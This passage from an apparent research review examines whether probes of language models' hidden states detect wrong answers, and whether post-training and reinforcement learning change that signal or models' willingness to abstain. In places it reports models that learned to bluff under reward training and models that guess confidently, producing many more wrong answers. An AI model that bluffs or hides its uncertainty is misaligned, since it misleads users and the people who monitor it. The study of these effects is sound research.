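| **Steering:** none | 53 | 60 |
| Best strength | 56 | 64 |
| Greatest strength | 47 | 64 |
| **Choosing from 12 solutions:** at random | 56 | 72 |
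| By the probe | 62 | 70 |
| By majority vote | 75 | 75 |
| Perfect choice | 88 | 91 |
| **Self-correction:** first answer | 60 | 70 |
| Revising every answer | 57 | 67 |
| Revising only wrong answers | 61 | 71 |
| **Patching:** none | 65 | 33 |
| Full replacement | 35 | 33 |
| Half-and-half blend | 0 | 7 |
| Subtracting the error direction | 65 | 47 |

For steering, they changed the hidden state *h* along the probe's direction, scaled to length 1 and written *ŵ*:

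$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

At α = 1, this removes the state's entire component in that direction. At α = 8, the strongest setting, it reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. The best gains were 3 and 4 percentage points.

Choosing among finished solutions is another same-question test, not a test of causation, because it does not alter the model's computation. All twelve solutions share the same difficulty, so a probe that mostly read difficulty would choose among them almost at random, which is close to what happened. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern from ten samples per question. The probe ranked answers to the same question better than chance but worse than it ranked answers overall, and counting how often each answer appeared worked about as well as the probe.

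In the self-correction experiment, the researchers let the models revise only answers that were actually wrong, and accuracy rose by one percentage point. Even perfect error detection would therefore have helped very little, because the models could rarely find the right answer on a second try.

For patching, Yuan and colleagues took problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They copied hidden states from a right solution into a new attempt, either replacing the existing states or mixing the two:

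$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}}$$

With an equal mix, Qwen2.5-3B solved none of the problems and its output became incoherent.

### What a failed patch can prove

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But a patch can fail either because the copied state contains nothing useful or because it doesn't fit the computation around it, and their results look more like the second. If the copied states were merely useless, Qwen2.5-3B should have kept solving about 65% of the problems. Blending in half of a correct solution's state also did more harm than using all of it, perhaps because the average of two states is unlike anything the model normally produces. If the patches disrupted the model's computation, they can't show whether the model uses the signal when it runs normally.

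Subtracting the error direction, a gentler change, raised Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 47%. All the patching percentages for this model are multiples of one fifteenth, so the sample was probably 15 problems and the gain was probably two, which is too few to tell whether the subtraction worked.

Patching can work in another setting. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to give only a final answer to school word problems, and it solved 8.7% of them. They then replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one taken from the model's own chain of thought. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, including most of those where the chain of thought itself had reached a wrong answer.

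This measure is generous because they tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers. A typical patch succeeded less than a third of the time. When they replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still gave the right answer. Successful patches also tended to make the model write out its reasoning, so many may have led it to work through the problem again instead of giving it a finished solution. Still, the experiment shows that patching in a hidden state can correct a wrong answer.

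In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) turned these patches into steering directions. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches succeeded and subtracted half the average of those whose patches failed. Before the answer began, they rotated the model's state vector to this direction without changing the vector's length. Mean accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% for ordinary chain of thought.

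Each direction worked only for its own question. Averaging the directions over a task left accuracy at 46%. The researchers also needed the reference answers to know which patches had succeeded, so a model could not find these directions unaided. The results show that better answers are reachable from the model's states, but not that the model has a general direction for correctness.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, ran a cleaner search for such a direction. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target, writing down each move and going back when a path failed. A program could check exactly whether the target was still reachable from each position. By the end of a trace, linear probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then tried steering the model with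 the probes' weights, with the differences between average states, and with vectors optimised to make a correct answer more likely. None of these improved reasoning consistently. Although the model is tiny, this is better evidence than broken patches that information can be easy to read but hard to steer with.

Other kinds of steering have improved reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes an intervention that acts only when a model's states drift too far from the average path of correct solutions. It raised accuracy on six-step school word problems from 75.4% to 83.0%. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), steering with directions specific to each phase of a solution raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH. Hidden states can therefore help to fix reasoning, but the experiments suggest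 that the direction that best predicts an error is often a poor one for preventing it.

### An early signal with difficulty held fixed

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin tested for difficulty more thoroughly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times on every token. Unlike R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it was itself trained with reinforcement learning. It received a few facts and rules and had to say whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin probed the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out responses that had already stated an answer by then.

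On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Kirin then fixed the analysis before repeating the test on 1,164 new questions. This time the comparison also used six facts about each question, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps.

| Information used | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
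| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states now added only 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Most of the early signal across questions was thus available from simple facts about the question. (One of these facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new question.)

The probe retained some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when both answered the same question. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, taken from 43 questions, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the other features. This result meets the second condition for the argument, that the signal concern the model's own answer, but it has a simple explanation, which is that the wrong answer in a pair usually came first. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored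 the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came first and in 52% of the others. It may have detected that the model was moving quickly towards an answer.

A word-frequency classifier did as well as the probe on the same 48 tokens, so the information was also in the text. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 same-question pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance.

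Kirin also ran the test on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model from which Ouro-RLTT was trained. The probe ranked 57% of that model's pairs correctly, compared with 72% after the reinforcement learning. The training may have strengthened the signal, but the earlier model's first tokens contained little reasoning, and the two models gave mixed results on different questions.

### Declining an answer instead of repairing it

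The four interventions by Yuan and colleagues were all meant to produce more correct answers, and none let the model abstain. Abstaining doesn't require a better answer, so the interventions' failure isn't evidence against the idea that a new reward could make models abstain when the signal indicates a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training might teach models to act on the signal.

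In Kirin's results for one model, seven ways of choosing a steering direction failed to improve the answers. But when a probe read the reasoning up to the final answer and kept the 70% of answers it scored highest, 92.6% of those were right. Ranking by surface features such as length and token probability gave 88.4%. The gain is modest, and an outside probe, rather than the model itself, chose which answers to keep.

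*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) separates the tendency to decline from the signal of being right. Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions with its reasoning mode off. A probe for correctness was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier using only features of the question, a difference within the noise. But among questions the model either declined or got wrong, a probe predicting which would happen was 7.4 points better than a classifier using only question features.

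Pushing the hidden state along a direction for declining to answer made every response begin like a refusal, but only about a third continued as one. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden states had the same effect. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left the right answers intact. This model can be steered towards declining, but its hidden states add little information about which answers are right. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, which suggests that dates in the questions prompted them more than any internal signal of error did.

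Kazei found a much larger correctness signal in Llama 3.2 3B. On two sets of trivia questions, the model's probe was 21 and 25 percentage points more accurate than the question features. Meta trained the Llama 3 models partly on refusals to questions that a model had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found nothing comparable in the reports on the other models. Comparing so few models can't establish the cause, but it raises the possibility that training to abstain builds a signal as well as teaching the model to use one.

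### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Even when a probe marks a solution as wrong, the model may not have the information it needs to go back to the right place. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. The researchers cut each wrong trace at many points and sampled new continuations from there. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. In other traces, continuations could still succeed near the end. In the rest, the chance of success disappeared at one step partway through.

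A probe trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for the larger model missed 47% of the wrong traces that were still recoverable and 81% of those that a single step had ruined. The probe therefore did worse when the model had settled on a wrong path, much as the probes of Orgad and colleagues struggled with errors that a model repeated consistently.

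This ordering depends on which probe reads the hidden states. The probe for the larger model gave a ruined trace a higher score than a recoverable one with probability 0.76. For a second probe, which read the same layers but was trained on the success rates of the sampled continuations, the probability was 0.40. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause, but the choice of probe does affect which errors look undetected.

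Subhnil and colleagues then trained a probe to identify the step where a trace went wrong. They compared it with a rule based only on length, which always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. In ten runs with the smaller model, the probe never beat the rule. Averaging several probes helped slightly in one of two training settings.

The hidden states may still contain the location of the error. The researchers labelled the steps from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point they tested, and for about half of the traces they read the last step's hidden state from too early a position. For now, the evidence that hidden states predict a failed solution is much stronger than the evidence that they show where it failed.

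### Signals that fade with unfamiliar wording

Wording is also a confound. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the separation between true and false statements survives changes that preserve meaning, using ten models from four families. They altered the statements with typing errors, extra punctuation, unusual word order, and translation into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

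To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words a low probability. For a text of *N* tokens *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>*N*</sub>, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The researchers found that perplexity closely followed how often the word sequences occurred in the public training data of one model family, OLMo.

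Probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar. The model's answers when asked whether a statement was true degraded even more. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the statements, so the decline in AUROC means the information itself had become harder to decode, not just that old probes failed on new text.

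The size of the decline varied. Among the models compared using a small neural-network probe, Llama 3.1 70B was the most fragile and Gemma-3 4B hardly changed, so a larger model is not necessarily more robust. Translation caused a large drop without raising perplexity, while negation caused no drop. On exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B normally answered correctly, the signal faded at about the same rate as on the full set. A model can therefore answer correctly on a standard test and still lose the internal distinction when the phrasing changes.

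Some of these alterations are unlike anything a user would write, and typing errors in a name can remove information as well as make the text less familiar. The statements also came from existing datasets. A model's own reasoning consists of words to which it assigns high probability, so probes on that text may degrade less. But users can phrase questions in ways that were rare in its training data. A reward for abstention could teach a model to use the signal where it is clear, but would help little where unusual wording has weakened it.

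## The signal followed through post-training

Most of the studies so far probed a finished model, so they can't show whether training created the signal, moved it or left it unchanged. Several studies from 2026 instead compare checkpoints of one model, which are copies of its weights saved at different points in training. Some developers of open models publish these checkpoints.

### Planted arithmetic errors in OLMo-2-1B

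Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested sharpening, a common explanation of why RLVR works. Under this explanation, a model can already solve the problems before the training, and the training makes it more likely to solve them on the first try. They compared 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600, from the RLVR run of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The tasks were the school word problems in GSM8K.

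The model's behaviour changed only a little. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more of the 128 problems in that test.

Bangera and Gupta took problems that the model had solved correctly and altered an early step of the solution, so that they knew where the error was. They added 3 to a number, swapped an operator, or scaled the step's result. If the step were 12 + 5 = 17, the altered version might have 15 instead of 12, a minus sign instead of the plus, or 170 instead of 17. The model then wrote the rest of the solution, sometimes carrying the error through to a wrong answer and sometimes repairing it.

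Bangera and Gupta then trained probes to detect the planted errors from the hidden states, using a new probe at each checkpoint. The main probe read layer 11 of 16, at a number in a later step that depended on the altered number. They had chosen this layer and token in advance.

For the errors made by adding 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, a spread of 0.042, which is about the same as the margin of error on a single estimate. The spread was 0.032 for swapped operators and 0.033 for scaled results. Bangera and Gupta conclude that none of the three changed with training. That is slightly too strong for scaled results, where they report an *R*² of 0.345. If this comes from a straight line fitted to the 13 checkpoints, an ordinary test gives a *p*-value of about 0.035, though any real trend would still be small.

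A flat result could also mean that the method misses changes, so they ran a control. They trained a probe on unaltered solutions to tell early checkpoints from late ones. Its AUROC was 0.93 at the answer token but near chance at tokens in the intermediate steps. RLVR had therefore changed the hidden states at the answer much more than the states leading up to it. The error signal remained despite this change. In a follow-up with five checkpoints, probes at the answer token detected planted errors with an average AUROC of 0.960, and the values varied by only 0.021.

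### What the flat curve leaves open

The comparison has no checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Step 200 is already partway through the run. According to *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, the model card from OLMo's developer, Ai2, the run started from a model named RLVR1, which implies an earlier round of the same kind of training. Ai2 reports GSM8K scores of 59.0 before any RLVR and 68.3 for the final model. Its scoring differs from Bangera and Gupta's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the improvement may have happened outside the part of training they observed. The signal stayed flat while accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but it might not stay flat in training that changes a model more. The model also writes solutions of roughly 180 tokens, far shorter than a reasoning model's traces.

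A planted error also differs from an error the model makes itself. A planted step leaves a visible inconsistency in the text and is often one to which the model would have assigned a low probability, whereas the model usually assigns a high probability to its own wrong steps. Orgad and colleagues' probes did worst on the errors that a model made consistently. The published sample sizes also suggest that Bangera and Gupta trained their probes on solutions the model had repaired, in which the final answer was right. Their result shows that the model remained about as sensitive to edited arithmetic, but it doesn't meet the second condition, that the signal concern the model's own answer.

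Bangera and Gupta infer that a probe trained before RLVR should keep working on later checkpoints. They didn't test this, because they refitted the probe at every checkpoint instead of reusing the original unchanged.

### Frozen and refit probes

Suppose a model's hidden states each consist of only two numbers. Two right answers, A and B, have the states (2, 2) and (2, −2), and two wrong answers, C and D, have (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The first number separates right from wrong, and the second reflects something else, such as the topic. A probe trained on these states learns to use the first number, and its AUROC is 1.

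Further training then rotates all four hidden states by 63 degrees. The frozen probe still uses the first number in each state, whereas the refit probe learns the new direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Answer | State before | State after | Frozen probe's score | Refit probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | (2, 2) | (−0.9, 2.7) | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| B (right) | (2, −2) | (2.7, 0.9) | 2.7 | 2.0 |
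| C (wrong) | (−2, 2) | (−2.7, −0.9) | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| D (wrong) | (−2, −2) | (0.9, −2.7) | 0.9 | −2.0 |

The frozen probe now scores the wrong answer D above the right answer A. It orders three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, so its AUROC falls to 0.75. The refit probe's AUROC is still 1, so the model has lost no information. The frozen probe would do no better than chance after a turn of 90 degrees.

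The cosine between the old direction *u* and the new direction *v* measures the turn:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 if the direction has stayed the same and 0 if the two directions are at right angles. In the example it is 0.45.

A frozen probe can also fail when the signal's direction hasn't turned. If training had added 5 to the first number of every state, the probe would have labelled all four answers correct. Its AUROC would still be 1, and a new cut-off would restore its accuracy. So a frozen probe's accuracy and AUROC can give different impressions of how well a signal has survived.

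Even a perfect refit probe doesn't show that the model's own later layers read the signal.

### A direction that turned under GRPO

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured a turn of this size in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, by comparing it with a public checkpoint that others had trained with GRPO on GSM8K. The probe separated prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recalling a fact, not right answers from wrong ones. Nabi used 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, chosen to be similar in length, and read the hidden state at the last token of each prompt.

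A probe fitted to each model separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. A single direction, the difference between the groups' average states, did equally well, but this direction differed between the two models. Averaged over the layers, the cosine similarity between the models was 0.453 for this direction and 0.445 for the probe weights. The similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15, and then partly recovered.

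In 1,024 dimensions, two unrelated directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so an average of 0.45 means the new direction is still partly aligned with the old one. Part of the apparent change in direction may come from how Nabi estimated the directions. When groups are this far apart, many directions separate them perfectly, and different methods give different ones. Even within the original model, two estimates of the direction, the difference of averages and the probe weights, had an average cosine of only 0.85.

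Nabi did not check how far unrelated directions turned. At the last layer, the two models' hidden states for the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.49, so the whole representation may have shifted, with no change specific to this distinction.

The refit probe's continued success is unsurprising. A classifier using only the words of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.99, and any working language model will represent the difference between a mathematics problem and a trivia question. Nabi never applied the original probe to the GRPO model, so the study doesn't show how much performance that probe would have lost without refitting.

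### When frozen probes keep working

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested a probe frozen before a GRPO run and probes refit at successive checkpoints. The run used a programming reward. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added unrelated text, and then asked for one name's task. The probes were trained to predict that task from the hidden state. Accuracy started at 86.4% and fell to 71.4% for the frozen probe and 79.2% for the refit probes.

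Refitting the probes therefore recovered about half of the loss. The unrecovered half suggests that the information had become harder to decode, but Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the two curves don't cleanly separate a turn in the signal's direction from a loss of information. In a further test on their programming checkpoints, with ten names in the prompt, the accuracy of refit probes showed no trend. This signal also concerns information in the prompt, not the correctness of an answer.

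Some other frozen directions have held up better after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, none of them reasoning models. The direction separating true from false statements was very similar in the two versions, and the direction from one could be used to steer the other. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed, and the pretrained model's direction had limited effect on the post-trained model. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a frozen probe kept an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in models that had learned to bluff through training with a reward.

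Where a probe reads may explain some of these differences. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) swapped probes between the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models. Probes that read the tokens of a given text transferred with little loss. Probes at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, transferred less well, and the loss grew in the deeper layers.

Bangera and Gupta's control showed the same pattern, with a large change at the answer token and almost none in the steps before it. Nabi measured the turn at the last token of the prompt, where training would probably change the states most. Developers monitoring a model's confidence in its answer often probe near that position, so they should recheck a frozen probe after each round of training.

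### Negated statements that base models misjudged

Laubrock tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that representation into an answer. One experiment used 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," with one true and one false statement in each pair. Laubrock asked the models whether each statement was true and scored each answer by how much more probable the model made "True" than "False".

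This graded score can be compared directly with a probe's score. Laubrock reports both as *d*′, a measure of sensitivity that converts to an AUROC of Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC above 0.998 before and after post-training. The table gives the AUROC of the models' own answers. During supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. The developers of three of the models released a checkpoint after this stage.

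| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.714 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.267 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | >0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.517 | – | 0.993 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.918 | – | >0.999 |
| Qwen3 8B | >0.999 | – | >0.999 |

Four pretrained models answered less accurately than probes of their hidden states, and post-training closed the gap. The Gemma results are less certain because the pretrained versions put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two answer words. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, supervised fine-tuning produced all of the gain, and later stages, including reinforcement learning, added no more.

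The pretrained OLMo 2 and Apertus models answered "False" to almost every statement. A general preference for "False" would lower every score equally and leave the AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain the AUROC results. Apertus's AUROC of 0.267 means it usually leaned more towards "True" on the false statement of a pair than on the true one.

The incentive account concerns the confidence threshold at which a model answers. A reward for guessing should lower that threshold, but it gives the model no reason to rank its answers badly. The errors on negated statements were ranking errors, and they occurred in models that had not yet received any reward.

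However, the probes' near-perfect scores may overstate what the pretrained models represented. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when its city and country don't match. A probe trained only on these statements can succeed by detecting the mismatch, even if the model has never combined it with the negation.

Another of Laubrock's tests supports this reading. In the pretrained models, probes trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", usually ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC of 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, such probes scored 0.69 and 0.98. The direction for truth in the pretrained models did not reflect the word "not". Showing that these models already represented the truth of negated statements would require a probe that works on a mixture of plain and negated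 ones.

Laubrock also located the improvement by copying hidden states from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one. In OLMo 2, copying the states of the statement's own tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though all later layers still came from the pretrained model. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the representation of the statement, and the existing readout could use it. In Apertus, copying those tokens' states transferred at most 23%, while copying the states of the tokens after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. That looks more like a new readout, although by layer 10 the later tokens' states already contain information from the statement. Laubrock's summary, that post-training changed how the models read out what they represent, fits Apertus better than OLMo 2.

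### Answers and probes that declined together

Laubrock also had the models judge 748 pairs of plain statements about diverse facts. These statements are closer to the questions that models hallucinate on. Here the hidden states held little information that the answers didn't already use. For the pretrained OLMo 2 model, the AUROC was 0.90 for the answers and 0.94 for the probe, and post-training hardly changed either.

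In OLMo 3 Think, the reasoning model of the group, the AUROC of the answers fell from 0.87 to 0.83 and that of the probes from 0.91 to 0.88 (in Laubrock's units, from 1.61 to 1.34 and from 1.89 to 1.64). Because the probes were refit after training, their decline indicates that the information at the last token of the prompt became weaker, or at least harder for a linear probe to read. If training had only made the model use this information less in its answers, the probes would have held steady.

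The drop is small, and the model might have kept the information at other tokens. Reinforcement learning is also an unlikely cause, because the answers had already reached 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning. Ravulapalli and Chadha likewise found the largest change at that stage. In their test of matching names to tasks, OLMo 2 7B made 194 errors in 400 trials after pretraining, 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after preference training and 48 after RLVR. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

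### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock's main experiments tested a different judgment, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes and classifiers based on word frequencies both did well on chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but the models' own answers were often near chance or below it. Across the six model families, post-training made those answers worse, lowering *d*′ by 0.34 on average.

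The training data may explain why post-training helped with one judgment and harmed the other. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data by keyword and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge who had written a text. The data for Apertus showed a similar contrast. A keyword search can miss examples, and the comparison is only a correlation, so Laubrock ran an experiment.

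Laubrock fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo 2 7B model several times on the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs used only these conversations, while others added about 2,000 news texts, each followed by a question about who wrote it and either a correct or a random answer. The table gives the approximate AUROC of the models' answers for each training setup, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct answers added | Random answers added |
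|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | 0.42 | >0.99 | 0.54 |
| Local newspaper articles | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Chat messages | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning on correct answers made the model much better at judging the authorship of the news and textbook texts. Fine-tuning on unrelated yes-or-no questions about the same news texts did not. Probes refitted to the fine-tuned models decoded authorship about as well as before, so the information was available from the start, and the examples taught the model to use it in its answers.

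On chat messages, the same training made the model's answers worse than chance. Different features mark AI-written news and AI-written chats, and a probe trained on news in the original model also ranked the chats backwards. Across individual messages, the fine-tuned model's answers correlated with this probe's scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random answers. The model had learned to use a signal that was already there, even where it was misleading.

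Of these comparisons between versions of a model, this one gives the clearest evidence that training can redirect a readout while leaving the represented information much the same. But authorship is a property of a text in the prompt, and even word frequencies can reveal it. A signal that the model's own answer is wrong may be weaker or harder to connect to the readout. Laubrock also trained the model to imitate correct answers rather than with a reward. The runs without added judgments did not reproduce the decline seen in the official fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't explain that decline.

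### A readout that training never taught

A model might fail to use a correctness signal because it never learned to connect the signal to phrases such as "I don't know", even if no reward encouraged bluffing. Pretraining offers little chance to learn this connection, because when the author of a web page writes "I don't know", the words reflect what the author knew rather than what a model trained on the page has stored. The argument from ignored knowledge assumes instead that the model could act on the signal and that rewards discourage it from doing so.

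If rewards for guessing cause the gap between probes and answers, the gap should widen during training with such rewards. If the readout is missing, the gap should exist before that training, and a modest number of examples might close it. Training on one kind of text might then not carry over to another, as happened with news texts and chats. Orgad and colleagues found gaps in pretrained models, as did Laubrock on authorship, which fits a missing readout better.

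A gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's doesn't by itself prove that the readout is missing. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct a counterexample with two possible answers. The model always gives the first answer a score of 0. It gives the second a score of −1 when the second is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model therefore always chooses the first answer, and a probe could find the right answer every time the model errs. Yet the output scores contain the same information as the hidden states, and adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every mistake.

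Something similar could happen with abstention. A model might always score "I don't know" below its guess, but by a narrower margin when the guess is bad. A penalty for errors would then only have to raise the score of "I don't know", which is the kind of change described in the incentive account. If the margin is the same for good and bad guesses, the model needs a new readout of the hidden-state signal. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing a probe of the hidden states with a classifier that uses only the output scores.

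Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison for the name-matching task in Pythia-1.4B, a small pretrained model. On the 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, they found no advantage for the hidden states over the output scores. The test had about 20 training examples per possible answer, so it could have missed an advantage. Still, the result shows that a model can answer wrongly even when its output scores are about as informative as its hidden states.

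Rewards may matter even where they did not create the gap. Under a right-or-wrong reward, abstaining scores no higher than a wrong answer, so training does not teach a model to develop a missing readout. A penalty for errors would favor abstaining over answering wrongly. But GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so if a model almost never writes "I don't know", developers may first have to teach the response by example.

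## Factual questions after three training pipelines

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reasoning training makes models hallucinate more. That April, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. DeepSeek, however, had reported that R1 answered more SimpleQA questions correctly after its reasoning training. Hu and colleagues see growing evidence that hallucination increases, but consider the effect of a complete training pipeline unsettled.

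If only some kinds of training raise the rate, the argument from ignored knowledge has to account for the difference.

### Conflicting benchmark results

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, used three tests to compare models with and without reasoning training. TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart HalluQA require free-form answers, which another model judges. In HaluEval, the model must pick the true answer from two candidates. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers.

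| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

Li and Ng conclude that reasoning training sharply increases hallucination. The DeepSeek and Qwen results fit this, but o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The lowest scores are also hard to interpret. Random guessing would score 50% on HaluEval, so a model that scored 11.6% either consistently preferred the false answer or, more likely, often failed to give a usable choice.

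They also offer a theory of why rewarding only the final answer could cause hallucination. Let *p* be the chance that a sampled answer is right, and *G* the update to the weights that a right answer produces. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer produces no update. The average update is then *pG*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)‖*G*‖², and the spread relative to the average is

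$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\|G\|}{p\,\|G\|} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This ratio is 1 when half the answers are right and about 10 when one in a hundred is right, so training on hard questions is very noisy. Li and Ng add that the model must keep varying its answers to find the rare right ones, and this makes it produce more false ones. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no reward and therefore no update, so training doesn't correct that answer.

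The theory better explains why an error might survive training than why training would add new errors. The part about varied answers also conflicts with several studies that Hu and colleagues collect, in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied.

### Fewer abstentions and more errors

A model that stops abstaining can gain a few right answers and many wrong ones, so its accuracy and hallucination rate can both rise.

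Zeng and colleagues counted the questions that models did not attempt in two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA. The table gives the combined counts for both sets and the accuracy on SimpleQA alone. For the two smaller model sizes, the last column shows the distilled model after further reinforcement learning.

| Family | Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Trained with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
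| Qwen 14B | Unattempted | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| | Accuracy | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 32B | Unattempted | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| | Accuracy | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | Unattempted | 480 | – | 81 |
| | Accuracy | 21.4% | – | 29.7% |

The 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL attempted about 2,400 more questions than the instruction-tuned one. It was right on 3.2% of the questions that only it attempted, which adds roughly 80 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. It would still score higher on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

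DeepSeek-R1 gave about 360 more right answers on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, while its accuracy on FreshQA hardly changed. It also abstained 399 fewer times across both sets, so the total number of wrong answers stayed about the same.

The questions that the instruction-tuned Qwen model declined were harder for the reasoning model of the same size, which answered 3.2% of them correctly, compared with 17.1% of the questions both models attempted. Qwen2.5-32B therefore had some usable information about which questions to avoid, even if it was only about their difficulty.

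At both Qwen sizes, nearly all of the fall in abstention already appears in the distilled models, and adding a reward then changed little. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces may have taught the distilled models to always answer, in which case a reward could still be the original cause. The distilled models also started from the pretrained Qwen models and skipped the training that taught the instruction-tuned versions to decline, so they may never have had the habit of declining that the reward is supposed to have removed.

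Abstention doesn't always fall either. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison by SimpleQA's developers in which o1 declined more questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

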